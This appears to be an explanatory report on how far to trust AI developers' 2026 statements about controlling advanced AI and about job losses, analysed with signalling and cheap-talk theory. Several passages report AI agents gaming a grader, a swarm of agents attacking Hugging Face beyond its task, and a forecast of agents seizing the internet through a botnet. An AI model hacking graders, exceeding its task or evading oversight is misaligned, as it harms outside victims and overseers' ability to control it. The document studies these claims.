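# How far to believe AI developers on control and jobs, and how their claims shape policy

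## Who makes these claims, and what they are about

An AI developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies sell access to their models, and their leaders also make public statements about whether humans can keep advanced AI under control and how much human work it will replace. Legislators, investors and voters often have little other information, because the newest models exist only inside the companies that train them.

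AI companies contradict one another about control and jobs. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the technology they sell might escape human control, and asked for slower development. Within days the head of Meta, which trains competing models, replied that each company already had the means and the incentive to go at a safe pace. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about jobs, though. Anthropic warns that AI may displace workers on a very large scale, while OpenAI considers a jobs apocalypse unlikely. When a company calls its own product dangerous, people are puzzled and look for a hidden motive. The motive for calling it safe is obvious, but readers can't tell from either motive whether the claim is true.

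The worry that humans will lose control of AI is much older than the companies developing it, though they may still find it useful for selling chatbots. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

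### The speakers

Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, warns about both control and jobs, mainly through its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now warns more about control and less about jobs than he used to. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, both quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

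Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he argues that companies face "significant liability" for harm and so have reason enough to be careful. Microsoft trains its own models and also builds products on other developers' models. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants advanced AI to stay under human control and to be more widely accessible. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks the way its competitor Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models, signed a 2023 statement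 on the risk of human extinction from AI.

Nvidia makes the chips on which much of the industry trains and runs its models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the broadcaster CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and guessed that the people predicting catastrophe had "ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate and wanted companies to put more engineers on the problem. His own motives are as open to suspicion as those of the people he accuses, because Nvidia's market value has risen with demand for AI and a slowdown in training could cost it sales.

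Employees sometimes criticize their employers on their own behalf. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A resignation like his is evidence about the developers but not a statement by one.

### Where the statements appear

Amodei favours long essays on a personal website. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, sets out the risks of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers it worth reading more for the remedies than for the warnings. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. Essays leave room for qualification. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, for instance, Amodei (2026) tells readers to avoid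 "doomerism", by which he means treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way as well as believing that doom is inevitable. But nobody cross-examines the writer of an essay, and much of the public sees only headlines about it.

Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg made their September 2026 statements in posts on the social network X, which have room for a position but hardly any evidence. Interviews and speeches have room for a little more evidence. Lawmakers can press witnesses who testify before them, and a witness who knowingly misleads the US Congress commits a crime. Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023.

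Developers also publish model safety reports, which describe how a company tested a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and what the tests found. These reports contain far more detail than any speech, but the company usually runs most of the tests itself and may withhold passages, as Anthropic did in the risk report it published in August 2026. A prospectus is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. It is written for investors, and carries legal liability for misleading them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, filed in October 2026, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

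### Control, alignment and loss of control

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct, restrict and stop an AI system, including when it is more capable than they are. Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) to tidy a mailbox, and it starts deleting contracts. If the worker can halt it, undo the damage and bar it from that folder, the agent is controllable in this respect. Most of the disagreement is about systems more capable than the people overseeing them. People may be right that users stop today's agents every day, and also right to doubt that anyone could stop a much cleverer system. Nadella said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, "must" remain under human control, but this states a requirement without showing that anyone can meet it.

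Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A failure came to light in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program that was grading them on a test. They pursued the grade instead of the good work it was supposed to measure. A system can be controllable without being aligned, and vice versa. A badly aligned system is a nuisance if its operators can switch it off at once, while a system that nobody can switch off might do no harm if it pursues what people want.

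Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is doing harm. For example, a group of agents might copy itself onto thousands of hijacked computers, so that its developer's engineers could not end the attack by shutting down their own machines. News reports often speak of AI "going rogue", which ABC7 Los Angeles defines as taking action beyond the assigned task. That definition is much easier to meet. The mailbox agent met it by deleting the first contract, even though its owner still had control.

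### Exposure and labour displacement

Claims about jobs similarly confuse exposure with job loss. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a bookkeeper has ten regular tasks and AI could do or speed up six, the occupation's exposure is 60%. The figure does not predict how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs. An employer might dismiss some, take on more clients with the same staff, or find that the four remaining tasks fill the day.

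Labour displacement means workers losing jobs, or not being hired, because AI does the work. If an accountancy firm used to take on four trainees a year and now takes on one because software drafts the accounts, it has displaced three people without dismissing anybody. This makes displacement harder to count than layoffs, since a fall in hiring counts only if AI caused it.

Evidence from spring 2026 shows that treating the two ideas as one can mislead. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* cites Stanford researchers who found that unemployment in the United States had risen since 2023, but mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had grown by more than 18% in a year while openings overall fell by 4.3%, even though programming is among the things AI does best. Particular groups, such as beginners,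 could still be losing work without it showing in these totals.

Layoffs are ambiguous too. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 employees after it projected at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for the year. If the cuts helped to pay for data centres, those people lost their jobs because of AI even though it did none of their work, and the case falls outside the definition. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any reduction in staff. Critics use the term "AI washing" for crediting AI with a layoff or a business result that has other causes.

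### Four kinds of statement

A single text from a developer may contain a measured finding, a forecast, a promise and a request for policy, and evidence against one may not count against the others. Amodei's essay, which started the September 2026 debate, contains all four in its opening pages. People who discuss developers' claims still tend to believe or dismiss them wholesale.

A measured finding reports something that somebody has observed or counted. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that the swarm had about 700 agents and that the victim was Hugging Face, another AI company. Computer logs could disprove the finding if they contained no trace of an intrusion or contained evidence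 that a person directed it. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on the incident, so the account does not rest on the word of OpenAI or its competitor Anthropic. According to ABC News, the testers had deliberately removed safeguards, both here and in similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. The incident therefore shows what such agents can do without those safeguards, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

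Some claims are forecasts. In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a comparable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. If no takeover happens by then, that would not refute the forecast, because Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of this, and the danger also depends on whether developers have improved alignment and safeguards. A fair test would be to remove the safeguards from the best agents available in September 2027, inside a sealed network, and see whether they could seize and hold large numbers of well-defended machines. If they failed badly, Amodei would have been wrong about the timing.

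Huang's 0% is also a forecast, and it is almost impossible to prove wrong. If 2030 passes safely, that will be consistent with both a 0% risk and a 5% risk.

Forecasts also change as opponents repeat them. In 2025 Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which employment statistics can test by 2030. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) reports that Huang called the idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", but that is a far larger claim than Amodei's.

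A promise commits the speaker to do something within the speaker's power. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic would break the promise if no such team started work, or if the team was denied access to the training process. "Employee-like" is a loose term, and employees' access varies widely, so the evaluators' description of their access will be better evidence than the company's.

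A request for policy asks a government to act. Amodei, for example, wants governments to require the other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators too. A request rests on premises that can be true or false, even though the request itself cannot. Amodei's premise is that competitors will not take adequate precautions unless somebody makes them. Zuckerberg denies this and points out that Meta held back its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. The premise would be false if most developers admitted evaluators voluntarily. If Anthropic lobbied against a bill that imposed the requirement, the premise might still be true, but few people would still believe that the company meant the request.

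Huang told CBS that the companies were "not asking for more laws" and wanted relief from existing ones. Amodei's text supports only the second claim. He writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support, which suggests that the companies would want legal room to cooperate. But a rule forcing every frontier developer to admit outside evaluators would be a new obligation.

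### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, publishes an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign a one-sentence statement that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- July 2023: Amodei testifies to the US Senate on AI regulation.
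- May 2025: Amodei issues the forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs.
- January 2026: Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*.
- February 2026: President Donald Trump says federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refuses to permit every lawful use of its models.
- May 2026: Altman admits to having been "wrong" about how soon AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs.
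- July 2026: OpenAI and then Anthropic disclose that their models hacked into other organisations during tests.
- Early August 2026: Meta discloses a similar case.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower development.
- 16 September 2026: the press reports Zuckerberg's refusal to join a coordinated slowdown.
- 19 September 2026: Trump announces a planned "AI Force" and promises not to stifle the industry's growth.
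- 23 September 2026: Altman and Amodei urge world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, according to Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*.
- 2 October 2026: news emerges that Huang challenged Amodei's warnings face to face, as told by Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files its prospectus.

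## When a statement from an interested party counts as evidence

The credibility of a statement depends on whether the speaker knows if it is true, whether the speaker means it, and whether anyone can check it. Arguments about AI developers are mostly about whether they mean what they say, but a speaker can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

A developer that reports tests of an unreleased model knows more about it than any outsider, but it also hopes to sell the model, so a reader may wonder how candid the report is. A forecast's weakness is more likely to be the developer's lack of knowledge. Altman may have believed the forecast about entry-level office jobs that he later called "wrong", but training language models does not teach anyone how fast law firms reorganise their work. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant his accusation, but colleagues with the same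 access stayed, and they may be better judges of the danger. Huang's 0% fails the third question.

A good check, such as METR and Redwood Research's reports on the Hugging Face attack, makes the other two questions matter less.

### What a warning or a reassurance is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a statement should change a listener's mind. For a warning, it is:

P(danger, given a warning) = P(warning, given danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

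Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. Suppose also that the firm would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, perhaps because warnings attract attention. In 100 such situations, the danger would be real in 20, and the firm would warn in 18 of them. It would also warn in 48 of the 80 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 66 warnings would be true, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%. If the firm warned in just 10% of the harmless situations, there would be 8 false alarms, and a warning should raise the estimate to about 69%.

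The same arithmetic works for reassurance. In every row of this table the listener starts at 20%, and the rates are invented for illustration.

| Statement | How often the firm says it if the danger is real | How often if it is not | Listener's belief in the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from a firm that warns readily | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Warning from a firm that seldom warns falsely | 90% | 10% | 69% |
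| Reassurance from a firm that nearly always reassures | 80% | 95% | 17% |
| Reassurance from a firm that seldom hides a danger | 10% | 95% | 3% |
| Warning from the firm that nearly always reassures | 20% | 5% | 50% |

People who accuse developers of exaggerating think the 60% in the first row is realistic or too low, and people who accuse them of playing dangers down think the same of the 80% in the third. Both figures are hard to measure because they describe what a firm would have said if the facts had been different. But even when a firm warns very readily, its warning should slightly raise the listener's estimate of the danger. The warning should lower that estimate only if the firm would warn more often when there was no danger than when there was.

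Ignorance makes a statement weaker evidence, just as insincerity does. An honest firm that cannot tell danger from safety will warn equally often in both cases, so its warning should leave the listener's estimate at 20%.

A second warning does not necessarily add as much evidence as the first. If two firms of the first kind reached their views independently, hearing both would bring the listener's estimate to 36%. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown after reading it, and they run similar businesses, so their agreement adds less than an independent warning would.

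### How much cheap talk can convey

A statement is cheap talk if making it carries no penalty in itself, whether it is true or false, and nobody can check it at the time. Such a statement can still be informative, as *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability while the employer does not. If a demanding job would overwhelm her when her ability is low and an easy one would bore her when it is high, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job simply pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing. A developer's boast about how capable its model is resembles the second case, because any seller would like customers to think its product is capable, whether or not it is.

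When developers make statements to governments, their interests often overlap only partly with the public's. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes what a speaker can convey in this situation. In their model, the speaker reports only a range in which the truth lies, and closer interests allow more informative reports. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrects errors in the original proof that these ranges exist, but the theorem itself is correct.

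In the standard example, applied here to AI, a developer knows the danger of its new model and a regulator does not. The danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator hears the developer's statement and then chooses how strict the rules should be, also from 0 to 1. The regulator wants strictness to equal the danger, while the developer wants it to equal the danger plus b. Both know the size of b, which is the developer's bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the strictness chosen and the strictness it wants.

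Let b be 0.1. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a developer who knew the danger was 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator could subtract 0.1 from every report, but the developer would expect that and report 0.7, so exact numbers are useless.

A vaguer statement can be credible because it leaves the developer no small exaggeration to make. Suppose the developer can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the regulator sets strictness at the middle of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A developer who knows the danger is 0.2 would like strictness of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". At a danger of exactly 0.3, the developer would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both options, so it has no preference between them. The dividing line has to be at this point, because with any other line, developers just to one side of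 it would gain by lying.

With two ranges, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b. At b = 0.25 it reaches zero and the lower range disappears, so a developer with that much bias or more can convey nothing. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for N ranges. The first has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, and each later range is 4b longer than the one before it. Three ranges require a bias below 1/12, and a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven.

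At b = 0.1, even a single dividing line cuts the regulator's expected loss by 63% compared with knowing nothing. When a developer leans towards alarm, its report of low danger is more precise than its warning, because the report covers only 0 to 0.3 and the warning covers 0.3 to 1. If the developer leans equally far towards reassurance, the line moves to 0.7, so its reassurance covers most of the scale and its rare warning is the more precise statement.

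Bias here means the gap between the response a developer would like and the one the public would like if both knew the facts, so even an honest developer can be biased. A developer might want stricter rules than the public does because its competitors would find them harder to meet, or because its founders care more about distant risks. It might want looser rules because rules delay products. The model assumes that everyone knows the bias, b, but outsiders disagree even about which way Anthropic leans. Huang's remark about "ulterior reasons" is a guess about other people's bias.

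Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people frequently revealed more than the theory predicts, and also report their own test of eight AI models in the speaker's part. The models mostly stated the true number plus their own bias, so a listener could recover the true number by subtracting the bias. An executive who expects listeners to make that correction will be harder to interpret.

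Communication can also fail because nobody listens. If an audience ignores everything a speaker says, the speaker has no reason to say anything informative, and the audience is then right to ignore the speaker. Game theorists call this a "babbling" equilibrium, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people usually behave this way. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

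### Several audiences, rival speakers and repeated dealings

The basic model has one listener, but an AI developer's public statements reach investors, customers, legislators and its own staff at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest. They describe a firm that wants bond raters to think it is doing well and its union to think it is doing badly. Neither would believe what the firm told it in private. In public, a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other, so it may tell the truth.

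Claims about jobs can work the same way. Suppose a developer must say publicly whether AI will displace many workers or few, and investors like to hear "many" while legislators like to hear "few". Suppose also that a false answer gains the developer 2 points with the group that likes it and loses 3 with the other. The developer then does best to be honest in public, although it would mislead either group if it spoke to that group alone. If investors matter more to it whatever the truth is, it will always say "many", and legislators will learn nothing. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives an example in which a witness increases the speaker's effective bias, which can reduce how much the speaker can convey.

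Competitors can also keep each other honest. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, explains that a listener who compares reports from two informed speakers may learn the whole truth if neither is very biased. AI developers only partly fit this case. Meta does not know everything Anthropic has seen in its unreleased models, so Zuckerberg and Amodei may disagree because they have different information. Both also benefit when customers think AI is powerful. Agreement between people with opposed interests is more informative, as when Huang, whose company could lose sales in a slowdown, calls safety concerns legitimate.

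Comparisons may be more credible than absolute claims. Sobel describes research in which a speaker cannot credibly state the size of either of two quantities but can credibly say which is larger. A developer that would exaggerate every danger might still be believable when it ranks hacking above biological weapons, provided it gains equally from alarm about either. The ranking is suspect if the developer also sells security software, because it then gains more from alarm about hacking.

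Developers also speak to the same governments year after year, which gives them a reason to protect their reputation. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) applies the Crawford–Sobel model to repeated dealings and finds that the listener benefits more from truth-telling than the speaker does. Reputation only encourages honesty if listeners eventually find out what was true. A legislator can look up how many accountants have jobs in 2030, but may never learn whether a danger that did not materialise was real.

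### What makes talk less cheap

A costly signal is an act or statement that a sincere person can manage but that would be too difficult or expensive for someone who did not mean it. In the economist Michael Spence's example, which Sobel retells, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability because able students find it easier to earn one. A large safety budget is little evidence that a company is careful if a careless company could afford it just as easily.

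*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of cost and applies them to AI. A public commitment to test models ties the speaker's hands, since breaking it would be embarrassing. Test facilities are a sunk cost, which the company pays at the start. Long-term verification is an instalment cost, which it pays over time. Research into more interpretable models is a reducible cost, because the company may earn back some of the money.

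Real cases are often ambiguous. Zuckerberg cites the months for which Meta held back its Muse agent, but the delay cost Meta much only if the agent was ready to sell, which outsiders cannot easily tell. Anthropic more visibly lost business over its restrictions in February 2026, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. This is good evidence that the company meant them, but it does not show that Amodei is right about how soon AI could escape control.

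*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes asking how hard it would be for a company to send a signal without doing what it stands for. Any company can publish a safety policy, but it would struggle to fake having outside evaluators who are free to say what they saw. The paper also warns that perverse incentives can change a signal's meaning over time. For instance, if governments rewarded companies for having safety teams, careless companies would hire them too.

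Promises about the distant future are also less reliable because the incentives and people behind them may change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that deters a government today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger, and its leaders or their aims might change. Both problems apply to companies. Customers' anger may restrain a developer that needs their money, but it may have less effect once AI has made the developer enormously rich. By then, the company may also have a different chief executive.

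Verifiable disclosure is different because the audience can inspect the evidence. Sobel explains why it tends to spread. If companies can prove how good they are and cannot lie, the best one publishes its proof. The next best then publishes too, so that nobody mistakes it for a worse one, and so on down the line, until people take silence as a bad sign. This reasoning fails when a company has a good reason to stay silent. Passages missing from a safety report might have contained poor results or instructions for an attack.

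Warnings are also easier to prove than reassurances. Sobel points out that a pianist can prove a certain level of skill by playing, but cannot prove that she is no better than that, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a developer can show that a model is able to break into a computer by letting it do so. A failed attempt proves much less, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or the model may have held back.

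A party that reports its results honestly can still choose which test to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge. The judge fully understands the test, starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants it flags are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone flagged. That is 60% of all defendants, even though only 30% are guilty and nobody has lied. A developer that picks its own safety tests has the same freedom, whether it wants the results to alarm people or calm them.

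Legal liability penalizes lying. *Truth and Deception* (2026) analyses an equilibrium in which talk conveys nothing when lying has no consequences for the speaker, but becomes fully informative when lying has even a small penalty. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that penalties need not be enormous to matter. Lies in Anthropic's prospectus would carry legal penalties that lies in Amodei's essays on his personal website would not, at least not in the same form.

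A track record is the most direct evidence of whether a speaker knows the subject. It has to include every forecast the person made on that subject, since anyone who makes enough forecasts will have some correct ones to cite. Amodei's jobs forecast will add to his record by 2030. Nobody has a record on controlling systems far more capable than people, because nobody has tried it.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

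People usually believe statements against interest, such as a car maker's announcement that its brakes are faulty. The announcement reduces sales, so the company would be very unlikely to make it if the brakes worked. In terms of the table above, such a statement has a very low false-alarm rate.

Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet does not clearly go against Anthropic's interest. It may frighten customers and invite regulation, but it also signals to investors that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Unlike a car with faulty brakes, an AI that can overpower the internet's defences sounds like a remarkable product, and critics call this kind of warning marketing.

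It helps to separate the claims in a company's statement and ask whether each was needed to advertise the product. Saying that AI agents are very capable helps the developer sell them. Admitting that it might not be able to control them is more awkward, and unnecessary for showing off their abilities. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked into other organisations, they could have demonstrated the same skill on their own computers. They had little to gain by adding that the attacks had hit outsiders, so that part is more credible than the implied boast. However, the testers had removed safeguards, which makes the admission less damaging and therefore somewhat weaker as evidence.

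Amodei's policy request is similarly only partly against Anthropic's commercial interest. Embedded evaluators would be intrusive for the company, but a legal requirement would impose them on its competitors too. Letting evaluators in when no competitor does is more clearly against its interest.

Reassurance can be just as ambiguous. When OpenAI says that a jobs apocalypse is unlikely, it serves its own interests by calming workers and legislators, but works against them by telling investors that AI may replace less labour than they hoped.

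### When a sound test does not support the claim

An honest speaker can report a real result that anyone can check and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offers policymakers three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the company test, and do the two match? Claims about abstractions such as intelligence need much more evidence than claims about things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic.

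The brief then lists five ways to check the match:

- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its results agree with an established standard?
- Construct validity: does it measure the intended ability, or something else, such as skill at taking tests?
- External validity: do the results hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: does it take account of what happens when people act on the scores?

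Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. They consider it a respectable test. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to claims about specialised science in general, since the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It largely fails to support the conclusion some developers have drawn from it, that a model has general graduate-level reasoning, though that may still be true.

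The brief concentrates on capabilities, but its questions apply equally to claims about control. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face does not show that a swarm could hold thousands of well-defended networks against people trying to remove it. Reassuring tests are limited in the same way. If a model behaves well in 100 simulated offices, its developer has evidence about how it behaves in those offices and similar ones. But the claim that people can control the model also covers situations the testers did not imagine, including ones in which the model can detect that nobody is watching.

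Exam results, like exposure figures, do not measure job losses. Passing every accountancy exam would be good evidence that a model knows accountancy, but how many accountants lose their jobs also depends on factors such as who is liable for a mistake.

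## Claims about whether advanced AI can be controlled

Developers make three claims about control: today's models are under adequate control, much more capable models will be too, and much more capable models may not be. Evidence for the first claim can be poor evidence for the second, because methods that control a weak model may fail on a stronger one. Someone can sincerely make both claims about future models if they think people will keep control if they are careful and may lose it if they are not. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI make both.

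Companies seldom argue at length that today's models are under adequate control. They imply it by selling the models, and they come closest to arguing for it in their risk ratings.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

In 2026 Amodei continued to believe that people can control AI, but he changed his mind about how much time they need. In January he wrote that the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully, and he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In June he thought serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind", and in September he asked for a slowdown.

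Amodei's two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. He wrote that this had sped up progress drastically since about the summer and could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He also wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

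In his latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

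This claim is about what is possible and leaves open how likely companies are to make the right choices. Amodei also does not describe what evidence would change Anthropic's mind, so outsiders could not tell whether the time to stop had come. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its alignment, which suggests that Amodei does not think the problem is solved.

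After endorsing Amodei's September essay, Altman wrote that AI could go "very badly" and, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), that its capabilities should not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". He added that slowing down did not mean stopping. He also acknowledged that companies' older safety frameworks dealt mainly with the release of finished models and did not cover models still in development, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that something is safe enough, before any training run it expects to raise capability significantly.

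OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written about the problem a week earlier in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He calls AI an intellect "we don't fully understand" and recalls realising in 2023 that machines would become meaningfully smarter than people within his lifetime. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, he thinks that no company should keep scaling up its models at maximum speed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who is sympathetic to the warning, writes in a summary also titled *An Alien Mind* that Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and believes that nobody is prepared for it.

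By the end of November, OpenAI was proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, would let companies raise the limits as safety methods improved, but they would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Amodei wants to limit how fast AI improves, whereas Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far ahead of people it gets. They still consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

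Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it does not measure control. Two models could predict text equally well while one was much easier to supervise. Altman and Brockman partly allow for this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But they do not say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, so nobody could break the rule yet.

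### Developers who expect AI to stay subordinate

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft believes people can build very advanced AI that always works for them. In a November 2025 essay, he called this "humanist superintelligence" and proposed building systems with a limited purpose and limited freedom to act. For example, a system that diagnoses diseases better than any doctor would not need to set its own goals. But Suleyman did not claim to know how to contain an AI that keeps getting smarter than people, and wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer. His confidence therefore rests on the choice to build limited systems, and depends on Microsoft's competitors making the same choice or on limited systems being useful enough that customers don't prefer unlimited ones.

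Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until around the end of 2025, is more confident. He argues that engineers should build AI that can only carry out objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails such as submission to humans. People often quote him for reassurance, but he has also argued that large language models, the kind of AI that Meta and its competitors sell, cannot be controlled in this way. He expects a different design to replace them. If he is right, his argument is reassuring only about that future design, not about ChatGPT or Claude.

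His proposal also doesn't solve the problem of choosing the objectives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a good score on a test, which is roughly what OpenAI had asked for. A guardrail against harming outsiders would have helped, but only if someone had thought to include it and had specified it unambiguously.

Zuckerberg said in September that companies have reason enough to be careful, but a company can have every incentive to solve a problem and still not know how. Google DeepMind is more guarded. Since September 2025, its safety framework has covered the possibility that a misaligned model might interfere with people's attempts to direct it, modify it or shut it down. According to ABC News, Musk responded to Amodei by citing his own 2014 post, in which he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He wrote it nine years before founding xAI, so he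 cannot have meant it as an advertisement for the company, and it cannot reflect what xAI has learned from its own models.

### The warning about a takeover of the internet

Amodei forecast that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with greater capabilities but "a similar level of *misalignment*" could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Many headlines left out the condition about misalignment. He was not predicting that developers would fail to fix the misalignment first.

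Security specialists disagreed about how plausible this was. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti thinks a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", since thousands of agents making passable decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive.

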